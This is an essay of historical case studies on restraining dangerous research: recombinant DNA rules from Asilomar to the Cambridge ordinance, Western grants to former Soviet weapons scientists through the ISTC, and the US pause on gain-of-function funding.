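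Detection is far better than it was then. The treaty's monitoring network will have 337 sites, and more than 90% of it is complete. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organization, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that about 250 experts practiced an on-site inspection in Namibia in November 2026. But they can't carry out a real one until the treaty takes effect.

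In the meantime, governments could arrange to visit each other's nuclear sites. Atwood and Winkie report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) that the Trump administration is pushing for an exchange of visits with China. On November 19 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks and set no dates, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

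Until such talks begin, each country's restraint depends largely on the others'. The 1992 American law allowed tests to resume if another country tested. In November 2026, a senior Russian diplomat said that Russia would answer any new test with proportionate measures and that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing (Comănescu, 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*).

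## Recombinant DNA: rules made by scientists, a funder and a city

In 1974 a group of biologists asked their own profession to hold off from certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique for moving genes from one species into another. The experiments had only just become possible, and no one had been hurt. Most of the work resumed the next year under a set of rules. A federal agency then wrote the rules out in detail, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them law.

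Recombinant DNA research is not known to have caused the epidemics its critics feared, and the danger was probably always small. The case is therefore weak evidence about how much restraint reduces a real risk, but better evidence about how people can restrain research before they know how dangerous it is.

### What biologists were afraid of

Bacteria carry some of their genes on small loops of DNA called plasmids. A scientist can take plasmids out of bacteria and use the same enzyme to cut both the plasmids and DNA from another organism, such as a frog. When the two are mixed, the cut ends stick together, and some plasmids close up with a piece of frog DNA inside. The scientist then puts the plasmids back into bacteria, which copy the frog DNA along with their own each time they divide. According to Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA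 Research*, the added DNA usually amounts to one gene or less, in a bacterium that has thousands.

The worry arose because most laboratories used the bacterium *E. coli*. Strains of it live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If a new gene made bacteria resistant to antibiotics, or came from a virus that causes tumors, it might spread among people before anyone noticed.

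The first objection came in 1971. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, heard about the plan from Berg's graduate student and telephoned Berg to warn him against putting such genes anywhere near a gut bacterium. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during most of the controversy that followed.

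By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had joined two plasmids carrying genes for antibiotic resistance and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Boyer described the work at a conference that June, and the next day the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy put Berg in charge.

### The Berg letter

Berg and his committee published their answer in July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), eleven scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, asked researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

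- giving bacteria the ability to resist antibiotics or make toxins when they did not already have it;
- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They also asked colleagues to think hard before putting animal DNA into bacteria, called for an international meeting, and asked NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would be delayed or lost.

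The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed. That is plausible, though hard to prove because nobody was inspecting laboratories. The technique was about two years old, the people who used it met at the same conferences, and its inventors had signed the letter. The request was also narrow and clearly temporary. The geneticist Roy Curtiss dropped experiments he had already begun and sent colleagues a 16-page memo on the dangers. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson was furious, partly because a word missing from the version of the letter in *Nature* made the request seem to cover research he had been doing for years.

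### Asilomar

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Berg chose the participants, about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until it ended. David Baltimore of MIT opened the meeting by telling the scientists that if they could not agree, there was no one else to turn to.

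They nearly failed. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without detailed restrictions. Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at NIH, refused to sign his panel's report because he thought it too lax about animal viruses. Many people objected to the rules for their own specialty.

Biological containment, an idea promoted by the British biologist Sydney Brenner, made agreement easier. Besides keeping bacteria inside the laboratory, scientists could use strains so weak that they would die outside it. This let researchers go back to work without first settling how dangerous the work was.

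On the third evening, some lawyers explained how an injured laboratory worker might sue, and one remarked that the secretary of labor could end up with the final say over the rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The next day they approved a provisional statement by a show of hands. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen.

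The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), is based on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. Protection should start high and change as knowledge improves. The scientists sorted experiments into four levels of risk and kept a few off limits, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins. They conceded that the first risk estimates would be "difficult and intuitive."

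### The NIH guidelines

The day after the conference, the new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. Permanent rules took another 16 months, partly because Fredrickson insisted on a public hearing, which dismayed the scientists who had written the draft. By then, he recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* (Fredrickson), the voluntary agreements were "losing their hold" and critics in several towns were threatening local bans. NIH issued its guidelines on June 23, 1976.

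The guidelines prohibited some experiments outright. Each of the others needed a level of physical containment (P) and a level of biological containment (EK):

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | the ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | safety cabinets for certain steps, and care to avoid airborne droplets |
| P3 | lower air pressure in the whole laboratory, so that air flows in and not out |
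| P4 | airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, airlocks, and showers on the way out |
| EK1 | K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to colonize the gut |
| EK2 | K-12 altered so that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside |
| EK3 | an EK2 strain that has also passed tests in animals |

Every university doing the research also needed an institutional biosafety committee to oversee it. These committees were not always the first to notice problems. In 1977 a local citizen complained to NIH that a Harvard researcher, Charles Thomas, was doing experiments that required more containment than his laboratory had. Harvard filed a report only after that complaint, according to Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*. Investigators later found that Thomas had essentially followed the guidelines but lacked NIH approval.

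NIH could enforce its rules only by withholding money, so it had great power over universities but none over anyone who didn't need its grants. The other main federal funders of the research, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture, adopted the same rules, but drug companies and professors working with private money could ignore them. Krimsky and Ozonoff (1979), in *Recombinant DNA research*, called this the guidelines' principal limitation. Decades later, American funding rules for dangerous pathogens had the same limitation.

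### Why Congress did not close the gap

In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new law could extend the guidelines to everyone. Members of Congress were already writing bills. Historians count 12 to 16 of them, depending on what they include. More than 100 witnesses testified, but none of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

Burke Zimmerman, a House aide who worked on the legislation, wrote in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that everyone involved expected to use the NIH safety standards. The dispute was over who would be in charge. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission that could license and inspect laboratories and fine violators up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Six of the 11 commissioners would have come from outside biology, which *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* (Fields) lists among the provisions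 scientists were fighting.

Kennedy also wanted to let towns set stricter rules than the federal government, but universities wanted federal law to override local law. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA and hired a lobbyist, while environmental groups lobbied on the other side. When an amendment weakened the override in one House bill, Harvard withdrew its support, and a committee chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement.

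Meanwhile, the case for a law was weakening. In June 1977, experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Scientists began telling Congress that they had exaggerated the danger. Zimmerman then helped prepare a much simpler bill, which would have applied the NIH containment rules to everyone for two years, with a $5,000 fine for violations. Fredrickson endorsed the bill, but it did not pass either.

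Zimmerman blamed the failures of 1977 on the many procedural amendments and on scientists who did not understand administrative law. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) suggests that lawmakers felt little demand for regulation once the benefits were visible. By 1978 scientists had used the technique to produce human insulin. The two explanations are compatible, because by the time the bills' supporters had settled their quarrels and had a simple bill, few people still thought it urgent.

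From 1980, NIH let companies submit their experiments for review but did not require it. Many companies did so, which gave NIH some influence over industry.

### Cambridge appoints a jury

Two universities in Cambridge wanted to do the research, and Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory for it. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein," according to Time's *Doomsday*. After two packed hearings in the summer of 1976, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments only, Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council later extended the moratorium, which lasted until February 1977.

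The council also wanted a board to study the question, and the city manager picked residents from different parts of the city. They included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a Catholic hospital, a physician, a social worker and a professor of urban policy. Talbot writes that none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. In a City of Cambridge letter (1976), the manager explained that he had ruled out a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones disagreeing and few experts had an open mind. He had also ruled out a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral people, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the rest.

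The board met twice a week for four months and, according to Cambridge Day, heard arguments from both sides much as a jury would. After more than 75 hours of testimony, its members agreed that P3 research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and his colleague Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's "sober judgement." Meselson's only reservation was that one precaution seemed stricter than necessary.

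On February 7, 1977, the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a total ban and voted 9 to 0 for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). Its main provisions were:

- The NIH guidelines applied to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it.
- P3 experiments had to use bacteria weakened to at least the EK2 level, and anything more hazardous was forbidden.
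- Laboratories had to check, as far as they could, whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' bodies.
- A city biohazards committee reviewed all proposals and visited laboratories.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could shut them down.

If NIH later lowered the containment required for an experiment, the city committee still had to agree. Cambridge had passed a law while Congress was failing to pass a national one. Five other towns and two states, New York and Maryland, also passed laws, but most of the country had none.

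Scientists can easily escape a local law by moving a few miles. Councilor Barbara Ackerman argued against a total ban by saying that scientists would carry on "in their basements in Belmont," the next town over, according to Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The ordinance gave them little reason to leave, because it allowed nearly everything they wanted to do. The seven-month moratorium was more disruptive. Workers in one Harvard laboratory complained that researchers in California had beaten them to a discovery in the spring of 1977. But Harvard's new P3 laboratories were not due to open until that May or June, so the moratorium was probably only part of the reason.

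In 1980 the council revived the citizens' board to examine commercial manufacturing (McKibben, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, 1980). In 2022, 45 years after the original vote, the city health department was still posting a version of the law (City of Cambridge, *Recombinant DNA Technology*, 2022).

### Loosening the rules

Fredrickson thought the NIH guidelines needed revision within six months of their release. Molecular biologists had written them without enough advice from specialists in infectious disease, who had a better idea of how unlikely K-12 was to start an epidemic. But NIH had not included a procedure for changing the rules, and hearings, environmental reviews and lawsuits kept them almost unchanged for two and a half years. One of the lawsuits was an attempt to stop an experiment designed to measure the risk.

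The revised guidelines, which took effect in January 1979, lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous ones. In return, outsiders got a larger role. The national advisory committee, which had started with 14 scientists, grew to 25 voting members, at least six of them with expertise in fields such as law, public health or the environment. Each university's biosafety committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. Anyone could now propose a change, and NIH adjusted the rules about every three months. By 1983, Talbot reported, scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories without any demonstrated hazard.

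Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, accused NIH in 1978 of "weakening the guidelines without any scientific criteria whatsoever." That was too harsh, given the Falmouth meeting, but he was partly right. NIH relied heavily on expert judgment about one strain of bacteria, and it did not publish a plan for testing the risks until 1979, after the biggest relaxation. A few years without an accident could not show that looser rules were safe, because laboratories had been working under strict containment. Better evidence came later, when laboratories took lighter precautions and there was still no sign of harm.

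### What people think Asilomar proved

Scientists, historians and others gathered in 2025 for the conference's 50th anniversary. In his welcome address, the historian Luis Campos described three competing memories of the original meeting: as responsible self-government, as needless damage to science, and as an elitist attempt to avoid regulation (Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

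The National Library of Medicine takes the favorable view that the moratorium slowed research briefly, and that common rules then helped the work proceed safely and eased public fears. People who want biologists not to create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image molecules, often look back to Asilomar too. The library's history also wrongly claims that no local controls became law. The mistake matters because it gives scientists all the credit for public trust, when a board of ordinary citizens and a law with penalties also contributed to it in Cambridge.

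Asilomar was followed by years of excessive containment, which supports the view that it hurt science. Fredrickson called the scientists' original decision honorable but thought it had set off "dangerous overreaction and exploitation." Berg was reluctant to say whether he regretted raising the alarm, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). Yet researchers produced human insulin while the strictest rules were in force, so the rules can't have been crippling. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, tells insulin users that they should be grateful for Asilomar as well as for genetic engineering, though it is much clearer that they benefited from genetic engineering than from the conference.

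Critics have accused the conference of elitism since it was held. Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private." Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter asking it to continue the moratorium until the public could take part, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. In *Dealing With Experts* (Science for the People), the group argued that researchers whose careers depend on rapid discoveries may weigh risks differently from everyone else. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, told Michigan Public (2025) that although the meeting was held because of concern about danger, the scientists there "were mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work." According to an anniversary essay reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, self-regulation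 gave scientists autonomy in the short run but led to distrust in the long run.

Critics also object that the scientists reduced a large subject to laboratory safety. The Asilomar statement is almost entirely about containment. It contains one sentence about possible problems with large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, and nothing about who should profit or whether anyone should alter human genes. But public officials kept the question narrow too. The Cambridge city manager asked his citizens' board only about public health. Congress had the best chance to go further. Zimmerman's bill included a commission to study the long-term uses of genetic engineering, but the bill failed. Kennedy had tried to set up a similar commission in 1975, with a bill that passed the Senate but died in the House.

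The restraint seems to have been only partly self-regulation. Scientists started it quickly on their own, when no official knew enough to do so, but their agreement was weakening within about a year of Asilomar. It lasted because NIH controlled the money, and it reached private laboratories in Cambridge because the city passed a law. It was also easier to organize in 1975, when one man could invite most of the field's leaders to a single conference center. Bossu (2025) reported in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* that the 2025 meeting ended without a joint statement.

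## Soviet weapons scientists: paying researchers to do other work

NIH got American biologists to follow its rules by threatening to withhold their grants. After the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, foreign governments used grants in Russia to draw people out of dangerous work. They paid tens of thousands of former Soviet scientists and technicians to do civilian research, mainly through the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow.

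The mass departure of weapons experts that many had predicted did not happen. How much the grants contributed to this is hard to judge, because most of the scientists had other reasons to stay. The grants also left them free to keep working on weapons for Russia.

### A broken treaty and unpaid experts

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, in 1972 and then secretly built the world's largest biological weapons program, according to GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000). GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits the government for the US Congress. The Soviet government hid much of the program inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug enterprise. Biopreparat's former deputy chief said that by the late 1980s the whole program had about 50 institutes and 60,000 employees, who made weapons from diseases such as smallpox, anthrax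 and plague.

President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program existed and ordered it to end. Thousands of people who knew how to make biological weapons then stopped being paid, as the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker described in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999). Nuclear, chemical and missile experts were in similar trouble. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, and senior scientists' salaries dropped below $50 a month.

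Some Soviet weapons scientists looked for foreign buyers for their expertise. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the biological weapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoirs that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in March 1992. He reportedly got no answer. In 1993 a Hong Kong company advertised files on "hundreds of former Soviet Union experts" in rockets and nuclear weapons, according to *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000). Later in the decade, Iranian officials offered biologists up to $5,000 a month.

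Western officials did not know how many people to worry about. In the early 1990s the usual estimate in Washington was about 500, counting only those who could lead a weapons program. Schweitzer thought this was far too low, because most countries that wanted such weapons already had program leaders and were looking for engineers and specialists who could solve particular technical problems. He estimated that 60,000 people had useful hands-on experience.

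### How the center worked

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed the agreement that set up the ISTC in 1992, and it began funding research in 1994. A smaller center in Kyiv followed a year later. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) lists what each donor had put into projects by March 2001, in millions of dollars:

| Source of money | Moscow center | Kyiv center |
|---|---|---|
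| United States | 126.6 | 32.7 |
| European Union | 98.3 | 6.3 |
| Japan | 36.4 | 0.7 |
| Other countries | 16.2 | 2.0 |
| Private companies | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Total | 283.2 | 45.3 |

To get a grant, a team of scientists wrote a proposal and sent it through their institute to their government. The government had to approve the project and certify which team members had weapons expertise. The center then passed the proposal to the donors, who each decided whether to fund it.

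In the United States, scientists judged the quality of the proposed research, and officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments looked for anything that might help a weapons program. They turned down a proposal for a rocket designed to launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads. They generally wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of each team. For one meeting in March 2001, they reviewed 148 proposals, found 92 acceptable and had enough money to fund 31.

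The projects included work on cancer drugs, nuclear reactor safety and cleaning up pollution. Senior scientists earned $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average Russian earned about $4. The center paid their wages directly into their personal bank accounts, and their institute got no more than 10% of a project's cost for overhead such as heat and electricity.

Before each payment, the center's staff checked the project's financial reports. They also spent a day at the institute at least once during each project, interviewing scientists in private and checking their timesheets. The worst violation the Kyiv center reported to GAO was by a scientist who had claimed pay for days spent in the hospital and later returned the money. American auditors also visited, but the institutes got 20 to 35 days' notice, which gave them time to hide problems.

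About 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects in 2000, but nearly half did so for 50 days or less, and only 3% for 200 days or more. Their project work added up to about 2,000 full-time jobs, according to a rough calculation from GAO's figures. Nobody monitored what the scientists did with the rest of their time, and between projects they could go back to their institutes' own research, which in Russia could include work on nuclear weapons. The program was meant to stop scientists from selling their knowledge abroad, and it did much less to stop weapons research inside Russia.

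By the end of 2000, the two centers had employed about 21,000 senior weapons scientists with money from all donors. Estimates of the total ranged from 30,000 to 75,000, so this was between 28% and 70% of them. By 2011 the ISTC had spent more than $850 million on over 2,700 projects and supported about 76,000 people, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*. That is roughly $11,000 per person over 17 years.

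### Asking scientists whether they would go

The best evidence about the effect of the grants comes from Deborah Ball, an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber, who surveyed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes in 2002 and 2003. They published the results in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). The ISTC program paid for the study to evaluate its own work.

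Ball said in a 2004 lecture, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, that the Ministry of Atomic Energy had refused to let the researchers into its institutes. The sample therefore left out the core of the nuclear weapons complex. Half of the scientists in the sample had received a Western grant, 12% had applied for one without success, and 38% had never applied.

Ball and Gerber asked the scientists whether they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and about 21% said they would. The figure was 12% among those who had received Western grants and 25% among the rest. (These two rates average out to less than 21%, perhaps because Ball and Gerber adjusted them for other differences between the groups.) Russian grants made no difference, according to a conference paper on the survey, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*.

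Women, older scientists and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Scientists who had worked on weapons were no more or less willing than their colleagues.

Most of the scientists surveyed approved of limits on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, and 61% said Western money had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with civilian uses. A later paper based on the same survey, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, found that younger scientists felt less bound by duties to society.

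Ball concluded that "the programs work." If the grants caused the whole difference between 25% and 12%, they roughly halved the share of scientists who would consider such a job.

### Did the grants cause the difference?

Scientists could tell an interviewer that they would consider a job in Iran without committing to anything. Many of those who said so might have refused a real offer, and the job might have had nothing to do with weapons. On the other hand, anyone seriously planning to sell secrets had a good reason to answer no.

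Few Soviet weapons scientists are known to have gone to work for foreign programs. Russian scientists told The New York Times in 1998 that at least five colleagues had gone to work in Iran, though most had rejected Iranian offers. Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), at the RAND Corporation, also concluded that few experts had passed on their knowledge. But scientists could do harm without emigrating. Tucker worried about people who advised foreign programs by email or sold copies of documents, and asking scientists about working in another country would miss most of them.

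The scientists who got grants may also have been different to begin with. A physicist who speaks good English and has friends at Western universities is more likely to win a Western grant, and probably less interested in moving to North Korea even without the grant. Scientists who applied and were rejected would make a fairer comparison than those who never applied, but there were only about 70 of them.

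The result for Russian grants answers part of this objection. If Western grants had simply gone to better scientists, who had less need of a job abroad, winners of Russian grants should have been less willing to leave too. But people who sought Western grants may already have felt closer to the West.

A different program offers a cleaner test. In 1993 the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to each of more than 26,000 Soviet scientists who had at least three publications in leading journals since 1988. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2011) compared scientists who had just enough publications to qualify with those who just missed. The two groups should be very similar, so any later difference between them is probably an effect of the money.

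Ganguli found that the grants more than doubled scientists' publications and kept some of them from leaving science, especially outside Moscow. The grants reduced emigration only in Moscow. Soros also gave an extra $1,000 to the research teams of the most successful scientists, and this money seems to have made emigration easier, probably because active researchers have better chances of a job abroad. The scientists in this study did basic research, not weapons work, and mostly emigrated to places like the United States and Israel. Still, the study shows that quite small sums could change what Soviet scientists did, and that funding meant to keep scientists at home can also make emigration easier.

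The timing suggests that the grants were not the main reason so few weapons experts left. Newspapers predicted an exodus in 1992, when salaries had already collapsed, but the ISTC did not fund any projects until 1994. Schweitzer and Tucker mention other things that kept scientists from leaving: loyalty to Russia and to their institutes, reluctance to leave family and friends, the security services, and some distaste for the countries that were recruiting. In the early years, most scientists also expected the crisis to end soon.

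By the late 1990s that hope had faded, so the grants may have mattered more. Tikhonov (2001) surveyed five of the nuclear cities and three missile enterprises and saw a high potential for weapons experts to sell their services. Most likely, Western money strengthened existing restraints and changed the decisions of a small number of people. That could still have been worth the cost, since a few experienced engineers might save a foreign weapons program years of work.

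### Paying the wrong people

The most damaging criticism concerned a separate program, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which the US Energy Department had run since 1994. It paid former weapons scientists to develop products with American companies, hoping to create permanent jobs. The department said the program had supported more than 16,770 people by April 2007.

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined 97 of the projects, which had paid about 6,450 scientists. More than half claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. These scientists received almost half of the money, according to the environmental group Bellona (2008). At least 972 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes told GAO that the money helped them recruit and keep young scientists who might otherwise have moved to the West.

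The Energy Department also said that the program had created 2,790 long-term jobs, or one for every six people it had supported, but the department had not checked the figure. It credited one institute with 350 jobs, but officials there told GAO that the institute had employed 160 people, most of them part-time.

The department agreed to document scientists' backgrounds better but denied that the program needed a full reassessment, according to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008). Parachini and colleagues argue that technicians, retirees and support staff can also pass on dangerous knowledge. That is some reason to run a broad program, but not to pay young researchers who never had such knowledge. The science centers were officially more selective, although the State Department could not independently check the weapons experience of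 the people it paid.

### Keeping the weapons institutes alive

Another objection was that foreign money might preserve the skills that made the institutes dangerous. The grants helped teams of experts stay together, as did the simulation work that American laboratories got in place of test explosions. GAO warned in 2000 that American support could sustain Russia's biological weapons institutes and keep their scientists in practice. It was especially concerned about joint research on dangerous diseases, for which the US government planned to spend about $36 million over five years. Scientists could later take what they had learned to one of the military institutes, which Russia had never allowed Americans to enter.

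Some conservative members of Congress opposed the joint research for this reason. Anne Harrington, who coordinated the programs at the State Department, replied that Russia would study these diseases anyway, so it was better for Americans to work with the key experts and steer them toward peaceful projects. The programs also let Americans see inside more than 30 of the roughly 50 nonmilitary institutes. Since the treaty had no inspectors, this was one of the few ways to learn what happened there.

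Both sides were partly right, depending on the institute. Grants produced real information at institutes where outsiders could visit and talk to the staff. At least four military institutes stayed closed. These were the most likely places for a secret program, and the grants provided no information about them.

### Temporary pay

Most of the early grants lasted one or two years, because nearly everyone expected the Russian economy to recover and provide permanent jobs. Critics called the grants bribery that the donors could not sustain. Schweitzer, who supported the programs, admitted that the critics were right about many projects. When the money ran out, the research was often too far from any product to attract companies, and the Russian government would not take over the funding.

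Russia's economy later recovered, but the Energy Department had no plan for ending its program. A senior Russian nuclear official told GAO that the program was no longer relevant because Russian scientists no longer posed a risk. The State Department had begun to "graduate" institutes that could pay salaries regularly and find other sources of money. GAO found that the Energy Department was still supporting 35 projects at 17 of the graduated institutes. By then the Energy Department had also extended its program to scientists in Iraq and Libya.

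### Russia leaves the center

In August 2010 President Dmitri Medvedev announced that Russia would withdraw from the ISTC. Russian officials had long disliked the center's tax-free status and suspected that it exposed the country to military and commercial spying. They also thought its work was finished, since most Soviet-era weapons scientists had retired or died and Russia was spending more on science. The state nuclear company, Rosatom, which handled Russia's side of the program, was now competing with companies from the donor countries. Russia let already funded projects finish and said it would leave by 2015.

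Bergstrom, who described the withdrawal for WMD Junction, wrote that many scientists still valued the center but no longer had the political influence to save it. Even the center's director guessed there would be "no great tear shed" if it closed.

The ISTC stayed open, and its headquarters have been in Astana, Kazakhstan, since 2015 (DKNews.kz, *Kazakhstan strengthens its role as a regional hub for science*). By October 2025 it had supported 85,000 scientists and more than 4,700 projects, costing about $1.5 billion in total (Angelieva 2025, *Kazakhstan*). Its goals in Kazakhstan now include helping local research grow, sharing technology, and improving safety and security. Its governing board met online in December 2025 to plan the next year's work.

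### When buying people out can work

Paying researchers to do other work can begin before governments agree on rules, and it can reach people whom foreign laws don't cover. But it reduces the danger only if the people who leave are hard to replace. Soviet weapons experts were hard to replace because they had spent years building and testing real weapons, which few people elsewhere had done. If a new graduate can learn the same work in a few months, an employer will hire one to replace whoever leaves.

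Paying experts to do other work is affordable only if there are few enough of them. At $22 a day, employing 500 scientists for a full year would have cost about $2.4 million. Employing Schweitzer's 60,000 would have cost about $290 million, more than six times what the two science centers spent on all their projects in an average year. This is why the centers paid so many people for only a few weeks or months.

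The donors also need to know who the experts are. This was easier in the Soviet case because nearly all of them had worked for one government at a limited number of institutes. Even so, the Americans had to rely on other governments to identify the experts, and those who had already left their institutes were much harder to find. Schweitzer mentions reports that Chinese enterprises were recruiting retired weapons experts in the Urals.

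The alternative must be something the experts want, though it need not match the highest offer. ISTC grants paid about $400 to $700 a month, far less than the $5,000 that Iran was offering, but they let scientists stay in their home countries, keep doing research and meet foreign colleagues. Many of the scientists had also lost most of their income, so even a modest grant was a large raise. People who urge AI researchers to leave their companies lack this advantage, because those researchers have well-paid jobs that many of them enjoy.

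## Dangerous virus research: cutting off public money

The Soviet science grants paid people to do safer work. A government can also refuse to pay for research it considers too dangerous. Since 2014 the United States has done this with gain-of-function experiments that could make a microbe more dangerous.

The United States has no general law against these experiments. But NIH has historically paid for the ones done in the country, so officials can stop much of the work by withholding grants, without waiting for Congress. They have rewritten the funding rules several times, but no version has applied to laboratories that use only private money.

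### The bird flu papers

The dispute began in late 2011 over two unpublished papers on NIH-funded research. The researchers had altered a deadly bird flu virus in ways that might let it spread among people, and some scientists feared that terrorists could use the papers as instructions. One foreign government considered a draft too risky to mail or email, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024).

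The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel advising the US government, first recommended publishing the papers with some details removed. In early 2012 its members had to choose between publishing both papers in full and publishing neither, and they voted to publish. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the panel, found the public health argument for publishing convincing but left the meeting exhausted and worried about what would happen if something went wrong.

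The vote left open whether anyone should do such experiments, since a virus can also escape by accident. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute that had paid for the research, argued in 2012 that the benefits outweighed the risks. *The Fauci factor*, by Wain-Hobson, quotes him as writing that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature and that scientists needed to stay ahead of it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the two studies, said the work had already shown that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccines. Another virologist, Vincent Racaniello, argued that nobody can tell in advance which research will prove useful.

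Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, doubted that the results would help much to predict pandemics. Virologists had found that a certain mutation crippled a common flu strain in the laboratory. The strain kept evolving outside the laboratory, and years later the same mutation helped a drug-resistant version spread around the world. A finding about one strain may therefore be wrong for another, or out of date by the time it is published. In 2014 Lipsitch and a co-author used records of infections among laboratory workers to argue that each study carried a small but real chance of starting a pandemic, and that safer methods could answer the same questions. Some prominent virologists replied that the two had misread the records and exaggerated the risk.

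Fauci was probably right that the next pandemic is more likely to come from nature, but this justifies the experiments only if they make a natural pandemic less likely or less deadly. The evidence that they do is still thin. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reviewed the evidence in 2026 and found that the research had improved scientists' understanding of how viruses evolve and spread. Experts broadly agreed that the work was inherently risky but disagreed about whether it had directly contributed to any vaccine or drug, according to CIDRAP News' *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*.

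### The 2014 pause and the secret committee

In the summer of 2014, mistakes at federal laboratories made the risk of accidents seem more real. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have come into contact with anthrax, the CDC accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus, and someone found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured NIH storage room.

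That July, Lipsitch helped bring together about 20 people, most of them academics, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some wanted a moratorium on the experiments, but others thought that went too far, so the group issued a statement calling for a careful assessment of risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed it, and hundreds signed a rival statement, Scientists for Science, which expressed confidence in existing safety standards.

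On October 17, 2014, the White House announced that it would pause new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Agency heads could make exceptions for urgent public health or security needs. The government also asked scientists with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. According to the U.S. Government (2014), officials expected to finish a permanent policy in less than a year, but they took about three years.

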